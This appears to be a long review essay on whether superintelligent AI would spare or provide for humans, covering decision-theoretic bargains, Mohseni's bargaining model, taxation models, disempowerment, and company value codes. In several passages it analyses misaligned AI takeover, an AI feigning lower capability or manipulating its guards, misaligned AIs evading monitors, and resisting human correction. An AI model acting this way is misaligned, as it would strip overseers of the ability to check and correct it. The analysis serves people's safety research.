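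Under causal decision theory, the hitchhiker should keep his money once he reaches the cash machine, because paying can't cause a rescue that has already happened. He should also keep it under evidential decision theory, since he already knows he is safe. If he follows either theory, the driver foresees that he won't pay and leaves him in the desert. Under functional decision theory, he should pay, because the driver's prediction depended on the same procedure he is now using to decide.

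| Theory | Near-copy | Rock marked "cooperate" | Hitchhiker in town |
|---|---|---|---|
| Causal | Defect | Defect | Keep the money |
| Evidential | Cooperate | Defect | Keep the money |
| Functional | Cooperate | Defect | Pay |

A hitchhiker who could foresee the outcomes of paying and not paying would want to commit himself to paying before the driver decided whether to rescue him. As with Gauthier's constrained maximisers, the commitment helps only if the other side can detect it. Suppose the rescue is worth 100, the price is 1, and the driver judges people correctly with probability q. Someone who would pay can expect 99q and someone who wouldn't can expect 100(1 − q), so willingness to pay is better if q is above about 50.3 per cent. If the price is 50, q must be above two-thirds.

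In the AI version, humans are the driver and the AI is the hitchhiker. Humans will build the AI, or let it out of a secure computer, only if it will later leave them a share of what it gains. This gives humans leverage while they still control that decision, regardless of what they might become.

### Can humans tell who will pay?

Soares argued in 2022 that humans could not make this bargain work, because they could not verify what the AI would do once it was powerful. Suppose they study an AI without fully understanding it, and guess that there is an even chance it will give them half the universe. They might release it rather than wait for the next AI, because they would expect to get a quarter of the universe on average. But they would also release an AI that intended to keep everything if it looked the same to them, and that AI would end up with twice as much as an honest one.

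If humans release an honest AI with probability a and a treacherous one with probability b, and the agreed share is s, honesty pays the AI only if

a(1 − s) > b.

When the share is a half, the honest AI must be more than twice as likely to get out. When the share is 0.1 per cent, it needs to be only about 1.001 times as likely. Asking for very little therefore seems to solve most of the problem.

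Soares replied that even a tiny ability to tell AIs apart is harder to achieve than it looks. Humans might approve honest AIs more often than treacherous ones in general, but what matters to a particular AI is whether they would have decided differently about it if it had been going to act differently. After its release, it could study the records and see that they had never looked at the part of its mind that determined how it would act. A single star system is only about one part in 10²⁴ of the resources within reach, and Soares thought a superintelligence could become more than 1 − 10⁻²⁴ certain that its makers had not been able to tell how it would act.

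He had further doubts about the humans' leverage. An AI might manipulate the people guarding it. A company might release its AI whatever the AI was going to do, because a competitor was close behind, and the humans would then be like the painted rock. If rival developers were close behind with similar designs, the AI might also bargain with the next AI in line instead, and that AI could undercut the humans by asking for a smaller share.

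Soares also argued that anyone able to make the bargain would not need it. To verify that an AI will keep a promise to do good, humans must understand its mind and specify what they mean by good, and with that knowledge they could probably build an AI that did good without a bargain. Checking a solution is often easier than finding one, so humans might be able to verify an AI that they could not build. But if they could check designs reliably, Soares argued, they could keep an untrustworthy AI switched off unless it would design a second one they could see would serve them, and offer the first perhaps 0.1 per cent of the universe in return.

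His case against relying on such a bargain is convincing as long as humans can't read an AI's intentions. It is less convincing as a proof that the AI would give humans nothing, because the AI would have to be extraordinarily certain about what its makers could have noticed. AIs may be much better at bargaining this way with each other. Oesterheld points out that their code can be read and copied, which may make reasoning about one another's choices especially important to them. Two superintelligences might then verify each other's promises while humans could verify neither's, so the ability to make binding agreements would favour the strong.

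### Would a superintelligence preserve its makers?

An online essay from 2026 argues that even a misaligned superintelligence might keep its makers alive as a precaution, because it could not rule out meeting another advanced civilisation or being in a simulation. Flourishing makers would be evidence that it could plan ahead and tolerate weaker agents. Killing them would be irreversible, while sparing them would take very little of its resources.

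A superintelligence that followed causal decision theory would preserve humans only as long as it expected their survival to bring about something it wanted. One that followed evidential decision theory might see kindness as a sign that it was the sort of agent that does well, but it might equally see ruthlessness as that sign. According to the essay, functional decision theory offers the best case, since a superintelligence might expect others that reason the same way to treat their own makers as it treats humans.

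That last step needs a broader policy, such as sparing any weaker party that poses no danger. A superintelligence doesn't gain anything if a distant AI spares its own makers, unless the superintelligence cares about those makers or can expect to benefit from that AI's restraint. Under the broader policy, it would benefit when a stronger agent spared it. This is the ladder again, and it works only if the superintelligence is updateless or doubts that it is at the top.

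Brain scans would also weaken the argument from irreversibility. Soares suggested that an AI might scan human brains before killing everyone, in case it later met aliens who would pay for the scans. The AI would then keep much of what made humans valuable in a trade without leaving them a planet. However, scans would be poor evidence of restraint, so this reply does not answer the argument that keeping its makers alive would reassure others.

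Other AIs might not need that reassurance if they could inspect the superintelligence's mind. The essay's author replies that opening one's mind to a stranger of unknown strength is dangerous because it could reveal weaknesses to exploit. Others can check whether a superintelligence's makers have survived without seeing into its mind, but they may be unable to tell whether the makers are really doing well. A superintelligence could force humans to look happy, or kill them and fabricate the evidence, and if observers expected this, they would stop asking. The author has no strong answer and calls this one of the weaker parts of the argument.

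Even if the precaution worked, it might do little more than keep some humans alive under close control. The author describes it as a conditional and temporary reprieve, and warns that a long, joyless existence could be worse than extinction. The precaution would also protect humans because of what they had made, so animals and other civilisations would benefit only if observers cared about them too. Humans' potential would count against them if the superintelligence feared they would build a rival.

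## What would protect humans once AI no longer needs them?

AI systems still depend on people to make chips, run power stations and repair data centres. While that lasts, humans have leverage that doesn't rely on simulators, distant civilisations or unusual decision theories. Mohseni concludes from a bargaining model that once AI can do without human help, humans and AI will not go on benefiting from each other unless the AI also cares about humans. This goes against the common hope that the mutual benefit will last however capable AI becomes.

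### How a peaceful bargain can leave humans worse off

A bargain guarantees each side only its disagreement point, which is what it would get if bargaining failed. But people who ask whether AI has been good for them will compare their lives with life before AI. The disagreement point can be much worse than that, because without a bargain the AI might attack humans or outbid them for land, energy and materials.

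In the model, humans and the AI divide one unit of resources. If humans get a share x, their payoff is

1 − e^(−sx),

where s is how productive resources are in human hands. Before AI, humans had the whole unit and s was 1, so their payoff was 1 − 1/e, or about 0.63. AI makes resources more productive, which raises s. Since the payoff depends on s multiplied by x, humans match their earlier position when x is 1/s. If s is 10, they need 10 per cent of the resources.

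The AI's output depends on its capability, κ, the share it keeps, and whether humans get enough to sustain their labour and institutions. If they don't, the AI's productivity falls to a fraction θ, which measures its independence from humans. At θ = 0 it can produce nothing without them, and at θ = 1 it doesn't need them.

Suppose that sustaining human labour takes 5 per cent of the resources, and that the AI cares only about its own goal. It can keep everything and produce θκ without human labour, or give humans a share x of at least 5 per cent and produce (1 − x)κ with their labour, so it will never give them more than 1 − θ. Humans need 10 per cent to do as well as they would without the AI, so exchange can leave both sides better off only while θ is below 0.9. Greater capability doesn't change this threshold, because κ multiplies both amounts.

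Even an AI that depends heavily on humans might not give them that much. Suppose a breakdown would leave humans with a payoff of 0.32, half of what they had before AI. An AI with nearly all the bargaining power, perhaps because it is more patient or can act faster, will offer only the 5 per cent that keeps people working. That gives humans a payoff of 1 − e^(−0.5), or about 0.39. They accept because 0.39 is better than 0.32, but they lose more than a third of their former payoff of 0.63, even without any conflict or waste.

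Mohseni tried more than 16,000 combinations of the model's parameters. In 62 per cent of them, some division would have made both sides better off even if the AI did not care about humans at all, but the bargain produced such a division in only 37 per cent. The difference came from the AI's bargaining power. These percentages depend on the ranges Mohseni chose, so they are not estimates of how likely each outcome is.

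### When human work isn't worth its price

The law of comparative advantage is economists' standard reason to think that humans would always have something to sell. A party that is worse at everything can still gain from trade, because the stronger party has better uses for its time. Mohseni reports that the economics writer Noah Smith uses this argument to suggest that most people could keep well-paid jobs even if AI surpassed them at every task. Smith allows an exception if energy can be turned into computing power, since starving humans to make more AI could then be profitable.

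Comparative advantage implies that humans add something to the AI's output, so θ is below 1. In the example, though, they have to add more than 10 per cent. The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky makes a similar point without a model in *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth*. He observes that the law of comparative advantage assumes that both parties continue to exist. It doesn't show that people can make more from the sunlight falling on Earth than a superintelligence could. Horses could still pull carts after motor vehicles arrived, but their work was often worth less than their hay, and the number of horses and mules in the United States fell by more than half.

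Some very unequal partnerships in biology have lasted, such as the one between animal cells and the mitochondria that supply their energy. Mohseni argues that they last because the stronger partner still needs the weaker one or controls its reproduction. A single-celled organism called *Monocercomonoides* lost its mitochondria after it acquired another way to do an essential job they had done. Domesticated animals survive, but their owners decide how they live and breed.

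If AIs competed for human help, they would offer more for it, but never more than 1 − θ, which is all it is worth to them. If several human groups can supply what an AI needs, they compete by accepting less and less, until each gets only its disagreement payoff. Computer chips would therefore give leverage to whoever controlled them, not to humanity as a whole. In one of Mohseni's examples, 5 per cent of the population controls what the AI depends on. That group stays better off than before AI until θ reaches about 0.92, even if the AI cares about nobody. The rest of the population, which Mohseni assumes has less bargaining power and more to lose from conflict, needs the AI to care a great deal by the time θ is 0.5.

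The other source of human leverage is the damage that people could do. Let γ be the share of its potential output that the AI would lose if bargaining failed. The most it will give humans is then 1 − θ + γ. At full independence this is γ, so in the example humans must be able to destroy more than 10 per cent of the AI's output to keep their old position. Being able to destroy 50 units gives them plenty of leverage when the AI could produce 100, but if its potential output grows to 1,000, γ falls to 0.05 and the threat is too weak. An AI that gives humans a share only because of such a threat would be better off if humans did not exist, so it would have a reason to try to disarm them.

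### How much would the AI have to care?

Once exchange and threats no longer work, humans can keep their old position only if the AI values their welfare. Mohseni represents its alignment by α, the weight it gives to the human payoff, and gives its own goal the remaining weight, 1 − α. An AI that doesn't need humans and has all the bargaining power will keep giving them resources as long as it values their gain more than its own loss. At the share where humans match their old position, an extra unit of resources is worth s/e to them and κ to the AI's goal. The AI therefore gives them more than that share only if

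α > κ/(κ + s/e).

The table shows the minimum α for three levels of capability, first if human productivity stays the same and then if it keeps pace with the AI.

| AI capability, κ | Minimum α if s stays at 10 | Minimum α if s = κ |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| 100 | 0.96 | 0.73 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.73 |

The individual numbers mean little because they change with the units used to measure the two payoffs. The trend in the middle column matters more, because it means that a sufficiently capable AI would have to be almost perfectly aligned. That trend depends on a premise Mohseni calls insatiable goals, that the AI's gain from extra resources keeps growing relative to what the same resources are worth to humans. When Mohseni repeated the calculations without this premise, none of the combinations required an α of 0.9 or more.

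Economic growth could make the premise false by making humans very cheap to keep, as in the last column. Mohseni accepts this but doubts that it would last forever, because people need some land, food and energy however good their technology is, while an open-ended goal can use any amount. An AI that could get what it wanted without taking anything from humans would also end the partnership but leave them no worse off than if AI had never existed. That reply is sound but limited, and it makes the amount of resources the AI wants more important than how capable it is.

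### The transition and the AIs that spread

Before AI becomes independent, humans can still refuse to develop it further. They have a reason to refuse if they expect worse terms later, because the AI can't credibly promise to keep today's terms. The same commitment problem drives declining states to war. Moderate alignment can make refusal more common. In one of Mohseni's examples, when alignment (α) is 0, humans stop development in 65 per cent of possible futures even though continuing would have been better for both sides. When α is 0.8, they do so in 86 per cent, because the present AI already gives them everything and they have more to lose. Such refusals stop only when α reaches about 0.995.

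Mohseni suggests binding AI to future terms while humans can still stop its development, because AI would have more say over any later agreement. A rule that stopped development at a certain capability level would strengthen AI's incentive to appear less capable than it is.

Even a well-aligned AI may not stay in charge, because an AI that leaves resources to humans has fewer left for copying itself than one that keeps everything. Suppose aligned AIs leave humans 10 per cent of their resources, and monitors catch a misaligned AI with probability q and take away half of its resources. Misaligned AIs then lose 0.5q of their resources on average, and they spread if that is less than 0.1, so monitors must catch at least one in five. Catching that many gets harder if AIs become better at hiding.

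If the monitors are AIs from the same population, detection gets worse as misaligned AIs become more common. With an initial detection rate of 90 per cent, misaligned AIs die out if they make up less than about 78 per cent of the population and take over if they make up more. With an initial rate of 25 per cent, the tipping point is 20 per cent. Developers who retire badly behaved systems and customers who abandon them are monitors too. While humans control which AIs get copied, the process is more like breeding dogs than natural selection. Mohseni's result describes what happens if humans lose that control.

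Having several generous AIs might not solve the problem, because each would prefer that the others support humans. AIs that spent resources on humans would grow more slowly than those that didn't. If even one AI with resources cared too little about humans, the human share would eventually fall until people lived no better than they did before AI, or worse.

### Would a selfish AI prefer to tax humans?

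Thompson (2026), in *Some Economics of Artificial Superintelligence*, is more optimistic about AI that doesn't care about humans at all. He imagines a superintelligence that wants zinc, which humans own. If people can punish theft without giving up too much, the AI buys the zinc. If it is too strong to punish but has rivals, people can move to the territory of a rival that takes less, so the AI limits its theft to keep them from leaving.

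If there is nowhere to go, the AI still has a reason to hold back because it wants zinc in the future. Suppose it can either steal everything now for a gain of 100, after which demoralised humans produce so little that it gets only 10 in each later period, or tax them and get 40 in every period. Taxing is at least as good for the AI if its discount factor is two-thirds or more. Thompson expects a digital mind with no natural lifespan to be patient enough to choose taxing, and warns that building AI to care only about the short term could therefore make it more destructive.

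He concludes that the worst outcome requires three conditions at once: humans can't credibly punish the AI, they can't escape to a rival, and the AI is short-sighted. Even an AI with only one chance to take anything might pay for zinc, because people could refuse to produce more than they needed to survive. The AI couldn't steal zinc that was never produced, so with a little patience it would do better to pay them in advance.

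All of this assumes that the AI wants what humans make. Suppose that after seizing the mines it could run them with its own machines and get 50 per period. Stealing would then bring more than taxing in every period, and a patient AI would have even more reason to steal than an impatient one. Refusing to work wouldn't protect humans either, because the AI wouldn't need miners. Thompson answers that even an AI that was better at mining might leave it to humans and use its own computing power for harder problems. This is comparative advantage again, and it fails once the AI can build enough machines to do both. He only briefly considers an AI that needs nothing from humans, suggesting that they might pay it to limit the harm it does, though they would have to find something it wanted.

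Thompson's model is a good account of the period when AI still needs humans. Being needed protects people's lives, but it can be bad for their welfare. Thompson accepts that the AI might enslave people, and argues that a patient owner would feed, educate and heal them as far as this raised their output. Farmers have the same kind of interest in their chickens. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*, an online essay, points out that animals on factory farms suffer because they are useful, and that a superintelligence with no use for humans would have no such reason to make them suffer.

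### Who would enforce the rules?

Law might protect people after their labour loses its value, much as it protects pensioners today. The economist Robin Hanson argues that shared laws matter more than shared values, and that humans could live on income from what they own. In *AI Rights for Human Safety* (2026), the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein propose giving AI systems the right to own property and make contracts. An AI with these rights could expect to gain from repeated trade with humans, and would risk those gains if it attacked them.

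Mohseni notes that Salib and Goldstein set aside the most capable systems, which "may simply not need anything from humans". The rights they propose for AI work by making continued trade worth more than betrayal, so they lose their effect as the gains from trade disappear. Pensioners keep their property without working, but they live under governments that need workers, taxpayers and voters, many of whom have elderly parents or expect to grow old. If the police, the courts and the army were all AI systems, property rights would depend on those systems' goals. A law that still protected people would need either an enforcer that cared about them or an AI built so that it could not break the law, and Mohseni counts both as forms of alignment.

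People could lose control without anyone breaking the law. In *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), the AI researcher Jan Kulveit and colleagues argue that states, economies and cultures have served human interests partly because they relied on human work and thought. As AI takes over that work, these institutions have less reason to respond to what people want. Governments funded by oil, for example, tend to be less accountable to their citizens than governments that depend on taxes. Even if AI stays an obedient tool, its owners would have less reason to respond to what everyone else wants.

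Protections might be easier to agree on before anyone knows who will hold power. MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025), in *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, suggest that the United States and China could each promise to respect the other's sovereignty and share the benefits if it develops superintelligence first. Most countries would prefer a guaranteed 20 per cent of an enormous fortune to a 20 per cent chance of all of it. Once a country has won, it no longer has that reason to share. Within a country, almost everyone might agree today to restrictions that prevent any small group from seizing the government, but people who later saw a chance to seize it would resist them.

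MacAskill and Moorhouse have human parties in mind, but a similar deal could suit an AI that is indifferent to risk. Suppose humans have a 20 per cent chance of staying in control, and the AI values twice the resources twice as much. The AI would rather have 81 per cent of the resources for certain than an 80 per cent chance of all of them. If humans value resources by their square root, a guaranteed 19 per cent is worth 0.44 to them, compared with 0.2 for the gamble, so both sides gain. But unlike a trade across possible worlds, the deal needs a mechanism in this world to make the winner keep it, and an AI that had won might be able to defeat any such mechanism.

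### Is slight concern enough?

An AI that didn't have to spare humans might still do so because it cared about them a little. In *But why would the AI kill us?*, Soares argues that an AI with no concern for humans would not spare them. It could use the energy stored in living things, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors, Earth would freeze. It might also want to stop humans from building a rival AI. Even an AI that wanted trading partners could take people apart and use the material to make better partners.

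The AI safety researcher Paul Christiano replied in a comment on the post that Soares should estimate how much the AI would gain. Christiano guessed that keeping Earth habitable would delay the AI's expansion by about a month and use between a billionth and a trillionth of its resources. A trillionth of humanity's resources is about $100 a year, and people spend far more than that on protecting nature and on respecting gods they don't believe in. With so little at stake, even a faint preference for or against human survival would matter more than the resources. A further comment argued that guarding people would also take few resources, since several superintelligent police officers for each human would need little energy compared with what humans use.

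Christiano still thought an AI takeover had about a 50 per cent chance of killing billions of people. An AI at war with other AIs might be unable to risk even a few days' delay, and a weak one might kill people because it had no safer way to win. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research reached a similar view. He guessed there was about an 85 per cent chance that a misaligned AI that had taken over would have at least a small motive to keep humans alive, either because it cared about them or because others would reward it. He thought there was about a 70 per cent chance that such a motive would exist and be enough to stop industrial expansion from killing most people. Including deaths from the takeover itself, he expected about half of all people to die, with a 25 per cent chance of extinction.

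One reader of Greenblatt's notes thought an AI that took over was only 10 to 15 per cent likely to care about actual people. The reader argued that its developers would have had to get a lot right for it to care, and that if they had, it probably wouldn't have taken over. This is a serious objection because it implies that takeovers would happen mostly where attempts to instil concern had gone badly.

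Yudkowsky argues that an AI would not have a reason to spare humans just because doing so would take few of its resources. Seen from the Sun, Earth takes up less than a billionth of the sky, so an AI that left a gap in its solar collectors for Earth would give up about the same share of the Sun's energy as $77 is of Bernard Arnault's fortune. Arnault could easily afford to send a stranger $77, but he won't unless he wants to. Christiano would agree, since his argument starts from an AI that wants humans to survive, if only slightly.

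Giving up a small fraction of resources isn't always a small sacrifice either. Suppose humans could match their earlier position with a billionth of all resources, which makes s a billion in Mohseni's formula. If κ is 1,000, α needs to be only about three parts in a million. But if the AI's goal gains so much from extra resources that κ is a trillion, α must be above 0.999. *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* puts the number of galaxies within reach at about four billion, so a billionth is four galaxies. An AI whose goals brought diminishing returns would lose little by giving them up. One that valued the last galaxy as much as the first would give them up only if it cared about humans more than about whatever four galaxies could produce. The argument that AI would provide for humans because they need so little therefore works for AIs with many mixed desires, as people have, but not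 for those with a single open-ended aim.

Soares and Yudkowsky also doubt that an AI that cared slightly about humans would care in the right way. In *Won't AIs care at least a little about humans?*, which accompanies their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they imagine an AI that devotes a billionth of the universe to "free people getting what they want". It might grant every wish until someone wished for the end of humanity. It might hold people forever to the values of the 2020s, or count nearly all living things as people and build a paradise for nematode worms. Humans who love nature might remove its parasites if they could, and an AI that liked humans might make similar improvements to humans.

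The examples show how vague "caring about humans" is, but several of them depend on the AI ignoring what people say. People could object to the worms, and an agent that wanted to help them would normally take their objection into account. Listening gives less protection against harms that people bring on themselves, because they might ask for each step towards a future they would have rejected at the start. How developers could instil the right kind of concern is a separate problem.

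### Surviving without a say

Keeping people alive is also much easier than giving them a say in the future. Greenblatt points out that an AI with only a very small motive to preserve humans might boil the oceans and keep people in a shelter, or scan their brains and run them as software. The AI could also let everyone alive today die and recreate humanity later from genetic data and internet archives, a possibility raised in the discussion under *Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline*.

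*Permanent Disempowerment is the Baseline* predicts a milder outcome. If AI cares about humans at least slightly, they survive and live very well on a tiny share of resources, while AI takes almost all the rest. Many people might consider this good, since most already live under governments they can barely influence. Soares and Yudkowsky call it a tragedy on a cosmic scale, because humans could have filled the stars themselves.

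People might also want the power to correct the AI, and Mohseni finds that an AI would need more than slight concern for people to accept this, even if its goals are limited. Let c be the weight people give to having control, and r the chance that they would use it to change the AI's behavior. If the AI would otherwise achieve its goal completely, it accepts their control only if its concern for them, α, is at least r/(r + c). With c at 0.2, the minimum is 0.71 when r is 0.5 and 0.82 when r is 0.9. More effective oversight requires an AI that cares more, because the AI has more to lose by accepting that oversight.

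Whether humans could still become peers depends on how much they get. In Christiano's and Greenblatt's estimates, most of what the AI would lose by sparing humans comes from delay, so humans might receive only Earth or the solar system. The essay argues that nobody could then grow to the level of the strongest AIs, because a given amount of matter can do only so much computing. Humans would have better prospects with four galaxies. Signals take years to travel between stars, which limits how large a single fast-thinking mind can be, so humans with that much material might eventually build or become minds as able as any AI. They would still hold only a billionth of the resources, and the AI would not have to deal with them as equals.

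On the trajectory view, the AI could therefore decide whether humans had moral standing by deciding how much to give them. It might give them more later, but they would have nothing to offer in return. The essay proposes waiting, perhaps for a thousand years or more, before building such an AI. It argues that nearly all the threats to human survival on that timescale come from people themselves, and that a world that could agree to wait could probably control those threats too. The main drawback is that people alive today might die of diseases that a superintelligence could have cured.

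## How should an AI's values deal with beings weaker than itself?

If an AI no longer needs humans, humans' future depends largely on what it values, and in Mohseni's model it may have to care a great deal about their welfare. AI companies now publish the values they want their models to have, and philosophers have proposed alternatives. None of these proposals bases its protection of weaker beings on their usefulness, so the protection need not end when AI can do without them. The proposals differ on which beings to protect and who decides what is good for them.

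### Keeping humans in charge

Microsoft AI published a draft of its *Humanist AI Code of Conduct* in September 2026. The draft ranks human control above capability, autonomy and finishing a task, according to THE Journal's *Microsoft Drafts AI Code of Conduct, Emphasizes Human Control* (2026). A model must let people shut it down, and must fail at a task rather than get round a rule. Revell (2026) reports in *Microsoft unveils code of conduct for AI models as safety concerns mount* that Microsoft intends the 37-page draft to guide its models from 2027. Reece (2026) quotes the draft's premise that "people matter more than AI" and takes this to mean that AI could never be humanity's peer.

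This premise protects people because they are people. A person who can never reason counts as much as an engineer, whatever either could become. But only some people give a model its orders. If they want to exploit animals or strip a young civilisation's planet of its resources, a rule that puts human control first gives the model no reason to refuse. The model's other values might give it a reason, but they rank below control.

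Anthropic also puts oversight first in the constitution for its model Claude. According to Fortune (2026), Claude should be safe first and ethical second, where being safe means leaving humans able to oversee AI during this period of its development. Claude may refuse to take part in something it thinks is wrong, but Anthropic doesn't want it to resist correction by lying or sabotage. That way, people can still find and fix any bad values that training has given Claude.

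Anthropic asks Claude to care about the people its actions affect and to give weight to the interests of non-human beings that matter morally. It also wants Claude to refuse to help anyone, including Anthropic, seize power illegitimately. People who seize power have usually needed soldiers and officials to cooperate, but AI could do that work instead. Anthropic therefore wants Claude to think of itself as one of the "many hands" that such a seizure needs. Its refusal could protect people who have no leverage of their own, as Britain's abolitionists used their votes on behalf of enslaved people who could not vote.

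The two companies also disagree about what they are building. In *Open Problems With Claude's Constitution*, Zvi quotes Anthropic describing its project as creating "non-human entities whose capabilities may come to rival or exceed our own". Anthropic expects parts of its current thinking to look wrong later. Zvi wants the company to promise to at least consult the latest Claude model before changing the constitution.

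Anthropic also says it is unsure whether Claude is a moral patient, a being whose interests matter morally. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft AI, attacks this position in *A warning about 'model welfare'* (2026). He maintains that AIs feel nothing, and argues that a system trained to think it might be conscious will act as if it were entitled to freedom and protection, and may then be impossible to control.

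Suleyman's worry about control is reasonable, but it isn't evidence about whether AIs can suffer. A reader discussing his earlier essay, *Towards Humanist Superintelligence*, feared that his position would lead to dismissing every ethical concern about digital minds. This also affects how AIs treat each other. A superintelligence would also be stronger than most other AIs, and if some of those could suffer, a superintelligence whose values counted only people would have no reason to spare them.

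OpenAI's approach is similar in some respects. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* describes how OpenAI reorganised its guidance for models in October 2026 around five values, including faithfulness to human intent and minimising harm. OpenAI wants its models to use good judgement when their instructions don't cover a situation, while remaining under human oversight.

### Care, and for whom

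Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, doubts that people can keep control of AI systems much smarter than themselves. At a conference in Las Vegas in August 2025, he proposed giving AI something like maternal instincts. A baby and its mother were the only case he knew of in which a less intelligent being controls a more intelligent one. Evolution has made it very hard for a mother to ignore her baby's crying. Hinton admitted he did not know how engineers could build such instincts into an AI.

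The proposal that an AI should love humans as a mother loves her children doesn't depend on what humans could become. Most babies grow up, but parents generally go on loving a child who will never be independent, and the AI would give people who can never gain power the same protection as anyone else. Because this protection depends on the relationship, the proposal does little for anyone outside it. The AI might take a young civilisation's metal to make humans richer, and it would spare animals only if humans loved them.

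Parents also overrule their children, partly because children can't yet judge for themselves. That authority normally ends when the child grows up, but humans might never outgrow a superintelligence's authority. The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li rejected Hinton's comparison at the same conference and called for AI that preserves human dignity and agency.

Other proposals start from what people want. In 2004 Yudkowsky suggested that a superintelligence should follow humanity's "coherent extrapolated volition", meaning what humans would agree on if they knew more, thought faster and had longer to reflect. Moret objects in *Taking Into Account Sentient Non-Humans in AI Ambitious Value Learning* that this process starts only from the wishes of humans alive today, and he proposes including every sentient being.

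Defenders of the human-only version reply that if animals deserve concern, people will realise this on reflection, and the AI will then act on it. Moret answers by imagining a version that starts only from men's wishes, or only from those of the AI company's chief executive. Men might decide on reflection to treat women as equals, but women would have good reason not to take the chance. Even if a good result were 90 per cent likely, the remaining 10 per cent risk would fall on those who had not chosen the process.

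Moret thinks the risk to animals is greater, because people care most about those who resemble them and already cause immense suffering on farms. A superintelligence could make the harm far larger. Humans who liked wild nature might spread it to other planets, along with the suffering of wild animals. The AI might also run enormous numbers of programs that could suffer, as parts of itself or in simulations.

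Moret's argument gives a convincing reason not to leave animals' protection to human goodwill. It relies on what beings can feel now, so it covers animals, the members of a young civilisation and any sentient person who can never become powerful. But it would let other beings outweigh humans if there were enough of them, a danger that Shulman and Bostrom's digital minds also pose. It is also unclear what a fish would want if it knew more and had longer to think. Moret accepts that other considerations could count against his proposal in practice.

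A superintelligence might also have its own idea of which experiences matter. Carlsmith (2024), in *Being nicer than Clippy*, imagines aliens who examine human brains and conclude that humans lack the precise kind of awareness the aliens value. Humans would then want the aliens to allow that they might be wrong. Van Belle gives a high confidence rating to a principle of this kind, that uncertainty about a being's sentience is a reason to protect it. He cites a 2022 British law that covers lobsters and octopuses.

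### Leaving others alone

Carlsmith's own proposal combines niceness with respect for boundaries, such as those around a person's body, property or country. He describes niceness as giving some weight to what others want because they want it. The proposal doesn't require the strong to decide what is best for the weak. His title refers to an imaginary AI that turns everything, including people, into paperclips. Carlsmith notes that a utilitarian with enough power would also have a reason to kill everyone, since their atoms could produce more happiness if rearranged.

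Carlsmith then imagines a group of humans who love paperclips. They obey the law, treat everyone well and spend their own money filling their garages with paperclips. Because they are unusually able, they gradually come to own most of the world by trading fairly. Everyone else keeps more than enough to live well by today's standards, but most of the galaxies become paperclips. He would consider this a catastrophic waste, but still very different from a massacre, because nobody has attacked anyone or taken what was theirs.

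An AI with these values would leave peaceful beings alone even if it disliked how they lived, and would help them when that took little effort. It would still stop someone from torturing a child, or perhaps a digital mind, in private. Carlsmith would apply the same values to how humans treat AIs. He thinks that if programmers could decide who had a say in the future, and chose to include all of humanity, they should plausibly also include any AIs with moral standing that already existed. Excluding such AIs because they aren't human would be speciesism, and if having different values were a reason to exclude them, it would be a reason to exclude many people too.

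Wei Dai replied that humans should keep their options open. They can share power later, once they have worked out whether they should, but they may be unable to take it back. Carlsmith answered that the programmers could use the same argument to avoid sharing power with the rest of humanity. Wei Dai saw a difference between taking power from people who already have it and giving AIs power they have never had. That difference supports caution about handing over power, but it gives no reason to harm AIs or ignore what they want.

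Carlsmith admits that boundaries are hard to draw. He asks whether wild animals own their territory but does not answer. One commenter pointed out that parents cross a child's boundaries when they send the child to school or have them vaccinated, so an AI would need some account of harm to tell these apart from abuse. Someone could also create huge numbers of minimal beings whose boundaries everyone else would have to respect. Another commenter, Steven Byrnes, suggested that future technology might make boundaries much easier to break than to defend.

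Under this proposal, a young civilisation would keep its planet but perhaps not the nearby asteroids it would need in ten thousand years, since Carlsmith doesn't think anyone owns a place just because they might reach it one day. A person whose impairment nothing could remove is a harder case. Carlsmith's tentative test for who counts includes how sophisticated a being's mind is and whether it would have been a good partner for cooperation in other circumstances. This test is close to the trajectory view and, like that view, may exclude such a person. Carlsmith says the test needs much more work.

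### Leaving the answer open

Bostrom recommends that a superintelligence respect the norms of a cosmic host, which leaves its values partly undecided. The online critic of his argument suggests a cautious version, in which the AI would give such norms little weight at first and more if evidence for them accumulated. How weaker beings would fare depends entirely on what the norms turned out to be.

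Petersen (2016), in *Superintelligence as superethical*, thinks a superintelligence might instead find the right values by reasoning about its goals. He argues that programmers can't write out a complicated goal in full. Even "make paperclips" leaves open whether staples count, or clips too small to hold paper. The AI would have to work out what its goal was by making its aims and beliefs fit together, as people do when they decide what they want from life. Petersen acknowledges the philosopher Allan Gibbard's objection that a tyrant who wanted as much suffering as possible could have consistent aims. He replies that a superintelligence would also hold certain beliefs that would steer it away from such aims, but the objection shows that consistency alone isn't enough to protect anyone.

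The table compares the proposals in the four test cases.

| Proposal | Humans | Animals | Young civilisation | Person who can never rise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human control first | Yes, while control lasts | Only if those in control want it | Only if those in control want it | Yes |
| Claude's constitution | Yes | Some weight | Probably some weight | Yes |
| Parent-like care | Yes, as dependants | Only if humans love them | No | Yes |
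| Concern for all sentient beings | Yes, though others could outweigh them | Yes | Yes, each sentient member | Yes, if sentient |
| Respect for boundaries | Yes | Unclear | Yes, on its own planet | Unclear |
| Deference to wider norms | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |

### Humans in the service of ants

Even an AI that sincerely serves weaker beings may fail them if it understands far more than they do. In *What Would It Look Like to Align Humans with Ants?*, Conitzer imagines that ants have somehow aligned humans to do what the ants would say they want. He tells the story in seven short memoirs by the humans.

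In some of the memoirs, the humans do only what ants can recognise as help. They build bridges and spear anteaters, but a fungus wipes out many colonies. In one version, the humans have identified the fungus and can lead infected ants away from the others, but they aren't allowed to develop an antifungal because that is too far beyond an ant's understanding. In another, they are only allowed to pass on information. They can tell the ants where to find food but can't explain infectious disease.

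Freer servants fail in other ways. One group enjoys killing anteaters, so it covers much of the land with anteater farms and releases the animals beside ant colonies so it can spear them. Some anteaters eat a lot of ants before they are speared. The ants could not have forbidden this in advance, because they have no concept of a farm.

Another group of humans treats the ant hill as sacred and fills many planets with laboratories to defend it. They have protected the ants from new diseases and are starting to deal with meteorites and volcanoes. But the ants will never leave Earth, although they might have liked to if somebody had altered their hills a little.

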